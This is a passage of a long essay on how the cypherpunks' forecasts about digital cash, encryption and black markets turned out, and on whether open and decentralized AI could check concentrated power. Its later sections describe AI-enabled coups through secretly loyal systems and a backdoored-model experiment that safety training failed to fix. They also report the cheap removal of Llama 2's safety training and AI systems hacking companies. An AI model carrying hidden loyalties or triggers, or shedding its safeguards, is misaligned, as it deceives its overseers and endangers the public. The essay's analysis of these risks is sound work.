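This is largely because governments collect most taxes from employers, shops and companies, which keep books and can't easily disappear. An employee whose tax is taken out of her wages can't avoid it by using a secret currency. American cryptocurrency exchanges must also report customers' sales to the tax authorities from 2025, and dozens of countries plan to start sharing such reports with each other in 2027.

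May knew that rich people could always hide some of their money without cryptography. In the *Cyphernomicon*, he described a "nest egg" scheme that he said required only "some discreet lawyers". In it, a woman sells a secret for a million dollars, leaves the money with a company and draws it as a consultant's salary over twenty years.

Lawyers also helped Roger Ver, an early investor known as "Bitcoin Jesus", whom the Justice Department indicted in one of the largest cryptocurrency tax cases ever. People familiar with the case considered the evidence "rock solid". *How “Bitcoin Jesus” Avoided Prison* (Asher-Schapiro and Redden, 2026) reports that he hired one of President Trump's former personal attorneys and stayed out of prison. Ver agreed to pay the government nearly $50 million. His bitcoins hadn't hidden him from the tax authorities, but access to officials saved him.

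The strong version of May's claim about power has failed, and only the weak version, that some people would use digital money to avoid some taxes, has come true.

### Silk Road and its successors

May's forecast about black markets was much more accurate. Silk Road, an online market that sold mostly drugs, opened in 2011. Customers reached it through Tor, free software that passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, much as the remailers passed on email. They paid in bitcoins, which the site held until the package arrived, and then rated the seller. May's manifesto had said that in anonymous dealings reputations would matter far more than credit ratings did in 1988, and Silk Road could not have worked without sellers' reputations.

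The FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, the founder of Silk Road, in a San Francisco library in October 2013, after customers had spent around $180 million on the site. Investigators could identify him without breaking any encryption because he had advertised the site on a public forum when it was new, and had later used the same username to post an email address containing his name. Agents seized his laptop while he was logged in. Two federal agents on the case stole bitcoins, and other investigators caught them partly by tracing the coins through Bitcoin's public transaction record.

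Ulbricht received a life sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. *Trump's Pardoned Favorite Drug Dealer Ross Ulbricht, Wonksplained* (Jones, 2025) calls the pardon a blatant favor to libertarians and cryptocurrency supporters.

Closing one market has never stopped the trade. AlphaBay grew to about ten times Silk Road's size before police seized it in July 2017. Many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa, which Dutch police had been secretly running for weeks to collect users' addresses. Hydra, an even larger Russian-language market, lasted until German police seized its servers in 2022. The operators of some other markets have disappeared with their customers' money.

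Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and banks, estimated that darknet markets took in about $2 billion in 2024. The United Nations once put the world's retail drug trade at over $300 billion a year, so the online share is under 1%. May correctly forecast that illicit goods would be sold this way. The police have not ended the trade, but they have kept individual markets short-lived and buyers nervous.

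### Extortion, murder and secrets

May's best forecast was about extortion. Ransomware works just as he described in 1997. An attacker far away breaks into a company's computers, encrypts its files and demands cryptocurrency for the key. Criminals had tried this since 1989, but it became a large industry only after they could collect payment in Bitcoin. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024.

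He was right about the crime but partly wrong about how it would work. After Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast, paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins in May 2021, the FBI traced the payment and recovered 63.7 of them within a month. Many of the gangs live in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens, so a government protects them at least as much as the cryptography does. The fall in payments after 2023 also suggests that "almost unstoppable" was too strong, since police disrupted some of the biggest groups and more victims refused to pay.

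May's forecast about evading sanctions has come true, probably on a larger scale than he imagined. He was thinking of individuals who saw no reason to honor President Clinton's embargo on Haiti. But the most successful user has been the North Korean state, so power has shifted to a government rather than to individuals. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI.

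The markets for assassination, which May called "inevitable", have produced mainly fraud. A site called Besa Mafia took bitcoins for murders around 2015 and 2016 and never carried one out. A Minnesota man named Stephen Allwine paid it thousands of dollars to have his wife killed, then killed her himself. In 2013 another site collected bounties on politicians, and no one is known to have claimed any. Buyers can judge a drug dealer by ratings from hundreds of small sales, but a hired killer can't easily build up such a record, and someone who has paid for a murder can't complain to the police.

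Trade in national secrets has been rarer than May expected. He thought "digital dead drops" would replace physical ones, such as Coke cans left under oak trees. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, an American naval engineer, tried to sell submarine designs to a foreign country for Monero, using encrypted email. The country passed his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as the buyer and persuaded him to deliver the files in person, which he did on a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich. The payment system worked, but it gave him no way to identify the buyer. The major leaks of the period, including Snowden's, came from people who weren't selling the information.

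### A data haven in the North Sea

In 1994 May wrote that data havens were "already springing up". The most serious attempt came six years later, when a group including the young cypherpunk Ryan Lackey opened HavenCo on Sealand, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast. The platform's owners had declared it an independent country, and HavenCo offered to keep customers' computers out of reach of other countries' laws.

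HavenCo attracted a lot of publicity but only about ten customers, most of them online casinos. Lackey left after falling out with Sealand's ruling family, and in 2003 he told a hackers' conference that the business had failed. The platform had been expensive to supply and difficult to connect to the internet. Few customers needed it, because a casino could get a license from a small but genuine country with better internet service. The platform also had no government to defend it, because none recognized it. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

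Sci-Hub, a website that gives away tens of millions of scientific papers against their publishers' wishes, is something like a data haven without the offshore platform. It has survived American court judgments since 2015 by changing its web addresses and operating from places those courts can't reach. It also partly bears out May's forecast about intellectual property, since researchers without subscriptions can now read most of what the publishers sell, though the publishers are still in business.

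### The people who rely on it

Apart from its effects on crime and tax revenue, digital money has let groups raise funds after banks and payment companies cut them off, and this is its defenders' best evidence. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents but had not been convicted of anything. WikiLeaks began taking bitcoins the following year, and Meiklejohn and colleagues sent it some for their research. When Nigerian banks shut the accounts of a women's group supporting protests against police violence in October 2020, the group raised money in bitcoins instead. No company had to approve either set of payments. This is called censorship resistance, and it was not available for payments over a distance before 2009.

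Brunton argues that people who get less publicity also need financial privacy. He told DW that the electronic benefits poor people receive from New York State can buy only certain things, so they are closer to tokens than to money. Payment companies that search their data for sex workers and freeze their accounts can drive those workers back to pimps. Rich people can usually arrange some privacy for themselves, and Brunton worries that privacy will become a privilege of the wealthy.

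Inflation has led far more people to use cryptocurrency than censorship has. Prices in Argentina rose by more than 200% in 2023, and many people there and in Venezuela have kept savings in stablecoins because their governments made dollars hard to get. This gives families whose wages lose value every week more independence in practice, which should count in favor of the power claim.

The protection is uneven. Someone in Caracas who holds Tether's coins is much safer from the Venezuelan central bank, but Tether can freeze the coins, and it cooperates with American law enforcement. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price is too unstable for holding next month's rent, and its payments are public, so the secret police can study the donations a dissident receives. Monero has no issuer and no public list of payments, but it is the hardest of the three to buy or spend. Chaum's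 approach survives in GNU Taler, a free-software payment system that uses blind signatures to hide the buyer while leaving the seller's income visible to the tax office. Taler still needs a large number of banks and shops willing to offer it, and DigiCash could not find enough of them for its own system in 1998.

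## Why did the tools change less than their makers expected?

By September 1994 the mailing list was two years old, and Tim May was already asking why most of what its members discussed had not happened. Only remailers and basic encryption existed as working software, and May gave five reasons for this in the *Cyphernomicon*. Later writers have argued that the software was too hard to use, that nobody could make money from it, that few people wanted it, or that people wanted someone else to run it for them. PGP, digital cash and encrypted messaging had such different outcomes that comparing them is a fair test of these explanations.

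### May's five reasons

The first reason on May's list was that many of the tools were hard to build. A programmer could write a simple remailer in days, but digital cash requires several parties to exchange messages in the right order, often with delays. Few published cryptographic methods were available as code that nonspecialists could reuse. Some of the ideas were also vague. May wrote that people knew what "encrypting" meant, but not what a "digital bank" was. Programs also had to work on many kinds of computers. PGP and the remailers did so because they used blocks of plain text, which every email program could handle. Finally, nobody paid the cypherpunks, and they had no part in the deals and standards negotiations that took up much of the software business.

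Programmers eventually solved most of the technical problems. Bitcoin has worked since 2009, and Tornado Cash relied on proofs far more elaborate than anything the cypherpunks had running in 1994. Plain text helps explain why PGP worked on so many computers so early, but not why so few people used it. Money wasn't enough either, since DigiCash failed despite having a paid staff and licensing deals with large banks.

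May was mostly explaining why a tool might not exist. Elsewhere in the document, he came closer to explaining why people might ignore a tool that did exist. He complained that people forgot their passphrases or taped them to their terminals on Post-it notes, and that remailers went down when their operators went on vacation. He noted that the military spends heavily to prevent such failures, but most casual users won't take the trouble.

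### Twelve people try PGP

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested whether ordinary email users could use PGP 5.0, which had a modern graphical interface and which its makers advertised as suitable for novices. They recruited twelve experienced email users aged 20 to 49 who had attended college but could not explain the difference between public-key and ordinary cryptography.

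Each participant played a volunteer in a political campaign who had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues in an encrypted, signed email. That meant creating a pair of keys, publishing the public one, finding the colleagues' public keys and using them to encrypt the message. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher played the colleagues and answered their emails. One colleague had an older type of key, which made the task harder.

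Only four of the twelve participants completed the task. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of these seemed to think that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Seven used their own public keys to encrypt messages to their colleagues, so only the sender could have read them. Another created a new key pair for each of his colleagues, apparently thinking that this was how to get their keys.

Twelve people is a small sample, but later software did no better. In a 2015 study, ten pairs of people tried to write to each other using Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those nine managed to exchange public keys, according to BuzzFeed News. One participant said they would have given up after five minutes and called instead.

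Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) examined the email of 37,089 people at a large university. Only 5.46% had ever used PGP or its main rival, S/MIME, even to sign a message, and only about 49,000 of the 81.6 million emails, or 0.06%, were encrypted. Even when two S/MIME users had already exchanged the necessary certificates, a step most people in the laboratory failed to complete, they encrypted an average of only 3.36% of their emails to each other. The researchers blame continuing trouble with keys, especially for people who use several email programs. That is plausible, but many of these people may also have thought most of their email wasn't worth encrypting.

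### Who wanted the encryption?

Narayanan (2013), in *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1*, separated cryptography for security from cryptography for privacy. When you type a card number into a shop's website, you, the shop and the bank all want to keep it from thieves, so you will all go to some trouble to protect it. Privacy often means hiding something from the other party to the transaction. A shop that accepted Chaum's pseudonyms would lose customer records that it could use or sell. Privacy tools can use the same mathematics as security tools, but one party often has a reason to refuse them. This distinction fits the record well, since nearly every shop on the web adopted SSL and almost none accepted ecash.

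Narayanan also thought that the cypherpunks' radical program had failed because few people wanted it. He argued that democratic governments rest roughly on the consent of the governed, so there is little demand for technology that would undermine them. People under oppressive governments have more reason to want such technology, and many use Tor. He added that some plans, such as Chaum's card computers, needed much of society to join in, whereas two people can start encrypting their email on their own.

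The history of digital money partly supports him. Argentines and Venezuelans turned to stablecoins when their own currencies failed, while Americans with safe bank accounts ignored ecash. But consent doesn't fully explain why people pay taxes. Many who accept their government would still like to pay it less, and they keep paying largely because their employers report their wages. A fairly small number of criminals also built ransomware into an industry without wide public support. Narayanan's remark that Bitcoin had had "essentially no societal impact" was reasonable in early 2013 but out of date within a few years.

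Narayanan did not think lack of demand explained the failure of more modest privacy tools. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (2013), he described a project he had led at Stanford to alert two friends when they were near each other without revealing either one's location to the service. A company would struggle to advertise such an app, because the promise sounds impossible and could make customers trust it less. Few programmers could build one safely. A 2009 study had found 11 popular web services with a flaw that every cryptography course covers. Companies also profit from reusing the data such a system would hide, and he thought only regulation was strong enough to change that.

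Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had listed his own reasons in *The crypto dream*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering that responded to an earlier talk by Narayanan. He agreed that the software was too hard to use. He added that bad products crowded out good ones because buyers couldn't tell them apart, and that governments could get around even the best encryption by exploiting flaws in the software on a person's computer. But he thought the main reason was that nobody could make money selling privacy, and experts had families to feed. PGP had been a labor of love, and Tor depended on money from governments and charities.

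Green ended by wondering whether the cypherpunks' dream had come true without anyone noticing, since he could reach an anonymous network in a few clicks and pay for things there with Bitcoin. Silk Road's customers were already doing this. He was right that few people would pay for privacy, but messaging apps later gave it free to people who already used them.

### Who runs the servers?

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal and helped design the encryption that WhatsApp uses, doubted that people's behavior showed what they wanted. *Privacy dies off* (Doyle, 2010) reports a speech in which he asked an audience in Johannesburg who would happily carry a government tracking device. Nobody raised a hand, but when he asked who carried a cellphone, the response was the reverse. People choose to carry phones, he said, but once all their friends make plans by phone, anyone who refuses gets left out.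 People who refuse to exchange email with Gmail users are left out in the same way.

In *Reflections* (2016), Marlinspike explained that Signal runs all its own servers because federated systems get "stuck in time". Email is federated, which means that many organizations run their own servers and exchange messages under common rules. A new feature works properly only after most of them adopt it. Email had gone decades without end-to-end encryption, while WhatsApp had just added it with a software update. Marlinspike ran his own mail server, but Google could still see most of his messages because the people he wrote to used Gmail.

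By 2022 enthusiasts were promising that applications built on blockchains, the shared public records behind currencies such as Ethereum, would free people from big internet companies. In *My first impressions of web3*, Marlinspike (2022) describes building a few. "People do not want to run their own servers," he wrote, and a phone can't store or keep up with a blockchain, so the apps have to get its data from somebody else's server. Almost all of them used servers run by one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, and accepted the data without checking it.

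Marlinspike also made a picture into a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain entry that is supposed to represent ownership of something. The picture changed depending on where people viewed it, and anyone who bought it would see a pile of excrement in their wallet app. The marketplace OpenSea removed the NFT. Although the blockchain still recorded it, it then disappeared from Marlinspike's wallet too, because the wallet app got its list of NFTs from OpenSea.

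*A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) described similar problems with attempts to build alternatives to Facebook, including Diaspora, which had raised more than $200,000 from the public. Spam is easier to catch when one company can see all the messages. Separate networks also have to agree on details as small as whether posts can include formatting, and on every later feature, such as polls or video chat. Decentralized networks have grown since then, but *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) still describes them as lacking mainstream adoption.

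Matthew Hodgson, a founder of the federated messaging system Matrix, conceded much of this in *on privacy versus freedom* (2020). His team took about six times as long to build the same features in Matrix as in their earlier centralized system, and about 35% of the active users they could see were on a single server. But he thought the freedom to choose a server, or write a new app for the network, was worth these drawbacks, and he didn't want everyone's privacy to depend on Signal keeping its values forever. *An Objection to ‘The ecosystem is moving’* points to the web, which has kept developing on top of one of the protocols that Marlinspike called frozen. The web is a good counterexample, but a website can add a feature without waiting for other websites, while a messaging service can't if the feature has to work with people on other servers.

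### What WhatsApp got right

WhatsApp manages encryption keys for its users, a task that had defeated Whitten and Tygar's volunteers. Each phone creates its own keys and sends the public one to WhatsApp's server. When Ana writes to Ben, her app fetches his public key and encrypts the message, and she never sees a key. Narayanan had correctly written that managing keys had to become "completely invisible" before consumers would accept it.

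His doubts about the companies have held up less well. He called it "nonsensical" to design consumer systems that treat the service provider as an adversary, because people worried more about nosy neighbors, employers and stalkers. His article appeared in the magazine's May/June 2013 issue, and newspapers published the first of Snowden's documents that June. Three years later, WhatsApp had encrypted its users' messages so that the company could not read them.

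His argument about incentives still helps explain why WhatsApp could adopt end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp had charged some users a small yearly fee and did not sell advertising based on what people wrote, so it lost little by giving up the ability to read their messages. Gmail used the text of emails to choose advertisements. But Google stopped doing that in 2017 and still did not make end-to-end encryption standard, so advertising can't be the whole reason. Marlinspike's explanation accounts for the rest, because Google doesn't control the servers and apps used by everyone its users email.

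Few people seem to have chosen WhatsApp for its encryption. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues interviewed 60 people in Britain, most of them students. Fifty said they mainly used whichever apps most of their contacts used. Many iPhone owners thought iMessage was more secure than WhatsApp but used WhatsApp anyway, because they could reach everyone on it. One woman had joined Telegram after her father recommended it as safe from eavesdropping, but didn't use its "Secret Chat" mode, the only one with end-to-end encryption. Access Now's *Busting barriers* (2016) had already observed that the encrypted products people adopt are the ones they don't know are encrypted.

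### Did this vindicate the cypherpunks?

Hughes was arguably vindicated, since a small group of activists wrote free encryption software that ended up protecting billions of people. May had expected people to adopt encryption as they learned about surveillance, but Snowden's leaks mainly prompted companies to adopt it, and they made the choice for their customers.

The customers now depend on those companies. WhatsApp's server sends Ana's phone Ben's public key, so whoever controls the server could substitute their own key and read what she sends. Ana and Ben can detect this by comparing a code on their phones, and since 2023 WhatsApp has kept a public log meant to expose such substitutions. Even with these checks, the server acts as a weaker version of the trusted registry that public-key cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

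A company can also stop offering encryption. Meta's Instagram had offered end-to-end encrypted messages as an option. *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) reported in March that the option would end on 8 May, officially because very few people used it. *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo* (Agenciafe, 2026) confirmed that it was gone by June. The option had always been off by default and was unavailable in many places, so the low use was partly Meta's own doing.

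Instagram's users can move to Signal, or to WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. Marlinspike argued in 2016 that the threat of users leaving keeps companies honest, because an app that finds people by phone number lets them switch without rebuilding their list of contacts. Hodgson replied that users must still persuade all their friends to install another app. The interviews support Hodgson, since so many people used what their contacts used. Whittaker's political explanation was that activists had left too much to the market. In a speech published by Signal, she warned against leaving decisions about basic rights to a handful of companies again.

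### Five questions for a decentralizing technology

The answers to five questions that someone could have asked about PGP in 1991 explain much of this history. One question is about choke points, which are parts of a system that a few parties control and everyone else needs.

| Question | Encrypted messaging | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Who must adopt it? | Most of a person's contacts | A saver needs only a future buyer; someone who wants to live on it needs employers, shops and landlords |
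| Who pays? | Meta for WhatsApp; donors for Signal | Users, through fees, and all holders, because new coins for miners dilute the value of existing ones |
| Who sets the default? | The company that makes the app | The people who run the software decide the network's rules, but an exchange decides how most newcomers hold their coins |
| Where is the choke point? | The company's servers and updates, and the app stores | The exchanges that turn coins into ordinary money |
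| Does it neutralize the resource on which the powerful rely? | Mostly, for agencies that read messages in bulk; no, for anyone who relies on metadata | It removes banks' power to refuse a payment, but not the state's power to tax wages or arrest people |

PGP did badly on the first three questions. Both sender and recipient had to learn it, volunteers wrote the early versions, and most people's email programs left it out. Its great advantage was that it had no choke point. WhatsApp did well on those three questions but had a choke point. In April 2024, Apple removed both WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the government's orders.

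The fifth question matters most for the power claim. Bitcoin weakened the banks but not the advantage of being rich, because mining pays most to whoever can buy the most machines and the cheapest electricity.

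## How is decentralized AI supposed to protect people from concentrated power?

People who use a closed AI model are in effect renting it. The developer can raise the price, refuse a request, change the model overnight or close the account. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it as long as they have a machine that runs it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that if AI becomes central to the future, owning a model rather than renting one could be the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Advocates of open and decentralized AI usually go further and argue that if enough people have capable models of their own, no company or government will be able to dominate everyone else.

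### Who makes the case

The most detailed version comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the network that Tornado Cash runs on. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favor of faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He called his view "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that both camps in the argument over AI had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He had also polled his followers about technologies too dangerous for everyone to have. On three platforms, large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whoever the monopolist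 was.

A month after that essay, Buterin made the connection to the cypherpunks himself in another, "Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again". In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he described his philosophy as extending the values of cryptocurrency, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, to other technologies. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, links his plans for AI assistants that run on a person's own computer to the cypherpunk motto "don't trust, verify". Such an assistant could check a contract or a proof for its owner, so the owner wouldn't need to rely on a company's website. Buterin has a financial interest here, since his wealth comes largely from Ethereum's currency and some of the tools he recommends run on blockchains.

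Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made the case to a much larger audience. In 2024 he wrote that open source would ensure that "power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (Fortune, 2025). Meta also had a commercial reason to give models away, as Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* pointed out. It earns its money from advertising, so it could undercut rivals that sold $20 subscriptions without hurting its main business. Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, promising everyone a personal AI agent. He cites inventors in bicycle shops and garages as precedents, rather than cypherpunks, but he compares the privacy he promises with WhatsApp's encryption.

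Meta's conduct has been less consistent than its arguments. Fortune noted that Zuckerberg had left himself the option to stop opening models, and Meta kept its first Muse Spark models closed. On the day of the 2026 essay, it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough for a personal computer. Three weeks later, it would not say whether it would open its newest model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October, it released a much larger open-weight model (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*).

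Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that Meta had unveiled stronger models, called Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and kept them closed. The license for Muse Spark Open is also restrictive. It requires a company that makes more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement before putting the model in its products, and it requires all users to accept a list of forbidden uses. So Meta gives away powerful models, but it decides which ones and on what terms.

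The developers of decentralized training networks want to end this dependence on one company's generosity. If people can train a model together over the internet, they don't have to wait for Meta to release one. Nous Research and Prime Intellect are two of the best-known companies working on this. Both have raised money from investors, some of them cryptocurrency funds. Prime Intellect also rents out computing power, and Nous coordinates its network through a blockchain.

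The supply of open models is a weak point. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi asks who will pay for them, since training takes far more hardware and energy than an ordinary open-source project. Some developers may be saving money through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If so, open models rely on spending by the closed companies they are meant to compete with. Chinese labs, which make most of the best open models, may also depend on state support that could end.

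Other advocates have less to sell. *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era* (O'Reilly, 2026), a speech by a publisher of programming books, reminded Python programmers that earlier developers had left them tools and an expectation of having a say in the future of computing. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026), a software engineer's essay, accuses a handful of companies of using fear of AI to lock everyone else out. The companies on the other side have interests too. In the summer of 2026, some of Silicon Valley's biggest firms signed a letter supporting open-weight models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had not signed. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position, which emphasized the danger of authoritarian governments building stronger models than American ones.

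### The argument in steps

The argument for decentralized AI contains the same four claims as the cypherpunks' forecasts:

| Claim | The advocates' version | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | People can run capable models on their own machines, and networks of computers can train new ones | Users of local AI, Nous Research, Prime Intellect |
| Survival | Nobody can recall a model once many people have copies | Duncan and many supporters of open weights |
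| Use | Billions of people will have agents that pursue their goals and keep their secrets | Meta |
| Power | People with their own AI will be able to check one another, companies and governments | Meta; Buterin, provided that defensive technology keeps up |

The power claim is the most ambitious. Its supporters don't usually set it out in full, but it needs something like these steps:

1. Anyone can run a capable model.
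2. No company or government can take the model away or secretly change it.
3. Enough people use such models, and the models serve their users rather than their makers.
4. The public's models and compute are close enough to the best that nobody has a decisive lead.
5. Attackers with these models don't do more damage than defenders can prevent.
6. People stay in control of their agents, and institutions still need people.
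7. People can therefore check one another, and no company or government can dominate.

Zuckerberg uses lawyers to explain why a balance might form. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would win cases he ought to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when the richer side can often afford better lawyers. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superhuman hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would all use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

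How much of this has to be true depends on the opponent. Escaping one company's control requires much less than resisting a government with an army and its own data centers. Succeeding at either doesn't guarantee that people will keep control of the AI systems themselves.

### Protection from companies

Open models give people the most protection against AI companies. A journalist can run one on her own computer to search a source's documents without any company seeing them. If the developer later decides that its models should refuse such work, her copy will still do it. Buterin described his own setup in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, but warned readers not to copy it and assume it was secure.

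Running a strong model at home is possible but expensive. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta says two Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. Matching a top subscription takes more expensive hardware, which *Conversations-32*, an online commentary, puts at about $250,000, or $50,000 a year if it lasts five years. The subscription costs $2,400 a year.

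People who can't afford the hardware to run an open model still benefit, because several hosting companies can offer the same one. If one company raises its price or bans a customer, the customer can switch to another. Leaving an AI company is also easier than leaving a messaging app, because customers don't have to persuade their friends to move too.

Meta's own agents would give people less independence. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information, but the agent would still depend on Meta's servers. Meta could also withdraw the private mode, as it withdrew encrypted messages from Instagram. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future supports open models, but he said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI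 risk*). Zuckerberg says that Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria for releasing models, but he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them.

Access to the same model also doesn't give people equal power, because some have more compute than others. Suppose a tenant suing her landlord can afford to run one copy of the superintelligent lawyer for an evening, while the landlord's company runs ten thousand copies for a month to search every previous case and test every argument. The tenant is better off than she would be without a lawyer, but the trial may be no fairer. Zuckerberg promises a free service, with an auction for people who want more compute. He says this will keep prices as low as possible, but the people with the most money can still buy the most compute.

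He recognizes an extreme form of the problem. In Meta's essay he writes that an AI system that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. If only one lab achieved this, it would need just 1% of the world's compute to match everyone else combined, because 1 × 100 is slightly more than 99. He proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build a great deal of compute and devote most of it to people's own goals. But the public would then have to trust the owners of the data centers, and open models were supposed to end that kind of dependence.

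### Protection from governments

A local model can protect an individual from some kinds of government surveillance. Nebraska police got Jessica Burgess's messages from Meta. If she had discussed the same matters with an AI model on her own computer, no company would have had a copy to hand over, although the police could still have seized the computer. Preventing a government, or someone inside it, from seizing power is much harder.

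Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, and coups can fail when those people refuse. The report's central argument is that advanced AI could do their work, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy. It describes three dangers, and open models would help with only some of them:

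| Danger | How it could happen | Would open models prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to one leader | A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him | No, because the public's models have no control over military systems |
| AI with a secret loyalty | The head of an AI project builds military robots that pass their tests but later carry out a coup | Partly, because outsiders can examine a published model, but armies may use closed ones |
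| Exclusive access | A few insiders have superhuman help with weapons, hacking, strategy and persuasion that nobody else has | Partly, if public models are nearly as good and the public has enough compute |

Publishing a model's weights lets many people look for secret loyalties, but these could be hard to find, and nobody can be sure of finding them all. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

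Open models address the danger of exclusive access more directly than other dangers, but their developers would have to keep up with the leaders. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" in AI. If he is right, a public model several months behind may not do much to limit the leaders' power. He also wants labs to give the government early versions of new models during training, so that officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems. This might well prevent cyberattacks, but officials would also temporarily have AI that the public did not.

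His argument about crime has a similar difficulty. He expects the police and the army to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more compute and so get more intelligence out of the same models. But the same advantage would also give them power over peaceful protesters and everyone else, unless courts, elections or the officials themselves restrained them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced AI systems with several independent parties, checking the systems for secret loyalties, and setting enforceable rules against using them for a coup. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. These measures would spread power without requiring developers to publish every model. A legislature or court with its own access to the best AI could probably do more to stop a coup than millions of people with weaker models at home.

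### What attackers gain

A company that runs a closed model can refuse a dangerous request, watch for suspicious patterns and ban a customer. It can't do any of this for a model on somebody else's computer. The model's training may still make it refuse, but anyone with the weights can train it further. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

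Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. The model's documentation, which Lambert quotes, also recommends that users add other safeguards, which a hospital might do but a criminal won't.

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI hacking is a real danger, but it doesn't show how much open release adds to it. Chan and Ortutay report that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions, but these incidents don't show what criminals have done with downloaded models. Zuckerberg points to a benefit of open release, saying that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used widely available ones to fix weaknesses during a security incident. Duncan considers cheap AI hacking one of the main worries but still opposes leaving the technology to a few firms.

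Who benefits from new AI abilities could depend on who gets them first. In early December 2026, the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after new advances in cryptography. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to produce more surprises of this kind and thinks some could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities. It also gives the leading companies, and any government they work with, sole use of those abilities in the meantime.

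Biological weapons are a harder case, because software updates can't protect people's bodies. Zuckerberg notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and he would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". But a developer can't recall an open-weight model after the first attack, for the same reason that a hostile government can't suppress it.

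### Trusted companies or better defenses?

One alternative is to leave the most powerful models with a few companies that take the dangers seriously. In November 2026 Alexander defended a version of this idea called "Plan C". The more careful companies would race ahead of the others and pause when AI was about to become extremely dangerous. They would use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up.

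Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answered with one of Alexander's own ideas. Years earlier, Alexander had praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks a race to build the strongest AI fails this test, since it doesn't favor the companies that deserve to win. Every company can believe that it is the good one and give the same reason for racing. He expressed only "medium confidence" in his views.

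He doesn't think giving everyone powerful technology is enough, either. In his 2025 essay he criticized enthusiasts for decentralized AI who pay too little attention to defense. If attacking is easier than defending, he argued, people live under a constant threat of catastrophe, and someone can offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. Wide distribution could therefore lead back to concentrated power.

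Buterin wants to develop technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He asks how an AI system might take over the world and matches each method with a defense. It could hack computers, so people need more secure software. It could create a plague, so they need cleaner indoor air, early warning of new diseases and vaccines that can be made in many places. It could manipulate people, so they need better ways to check information. Most of these defenses would also help against human attackers, and none requires anyone to decide who the good people are.

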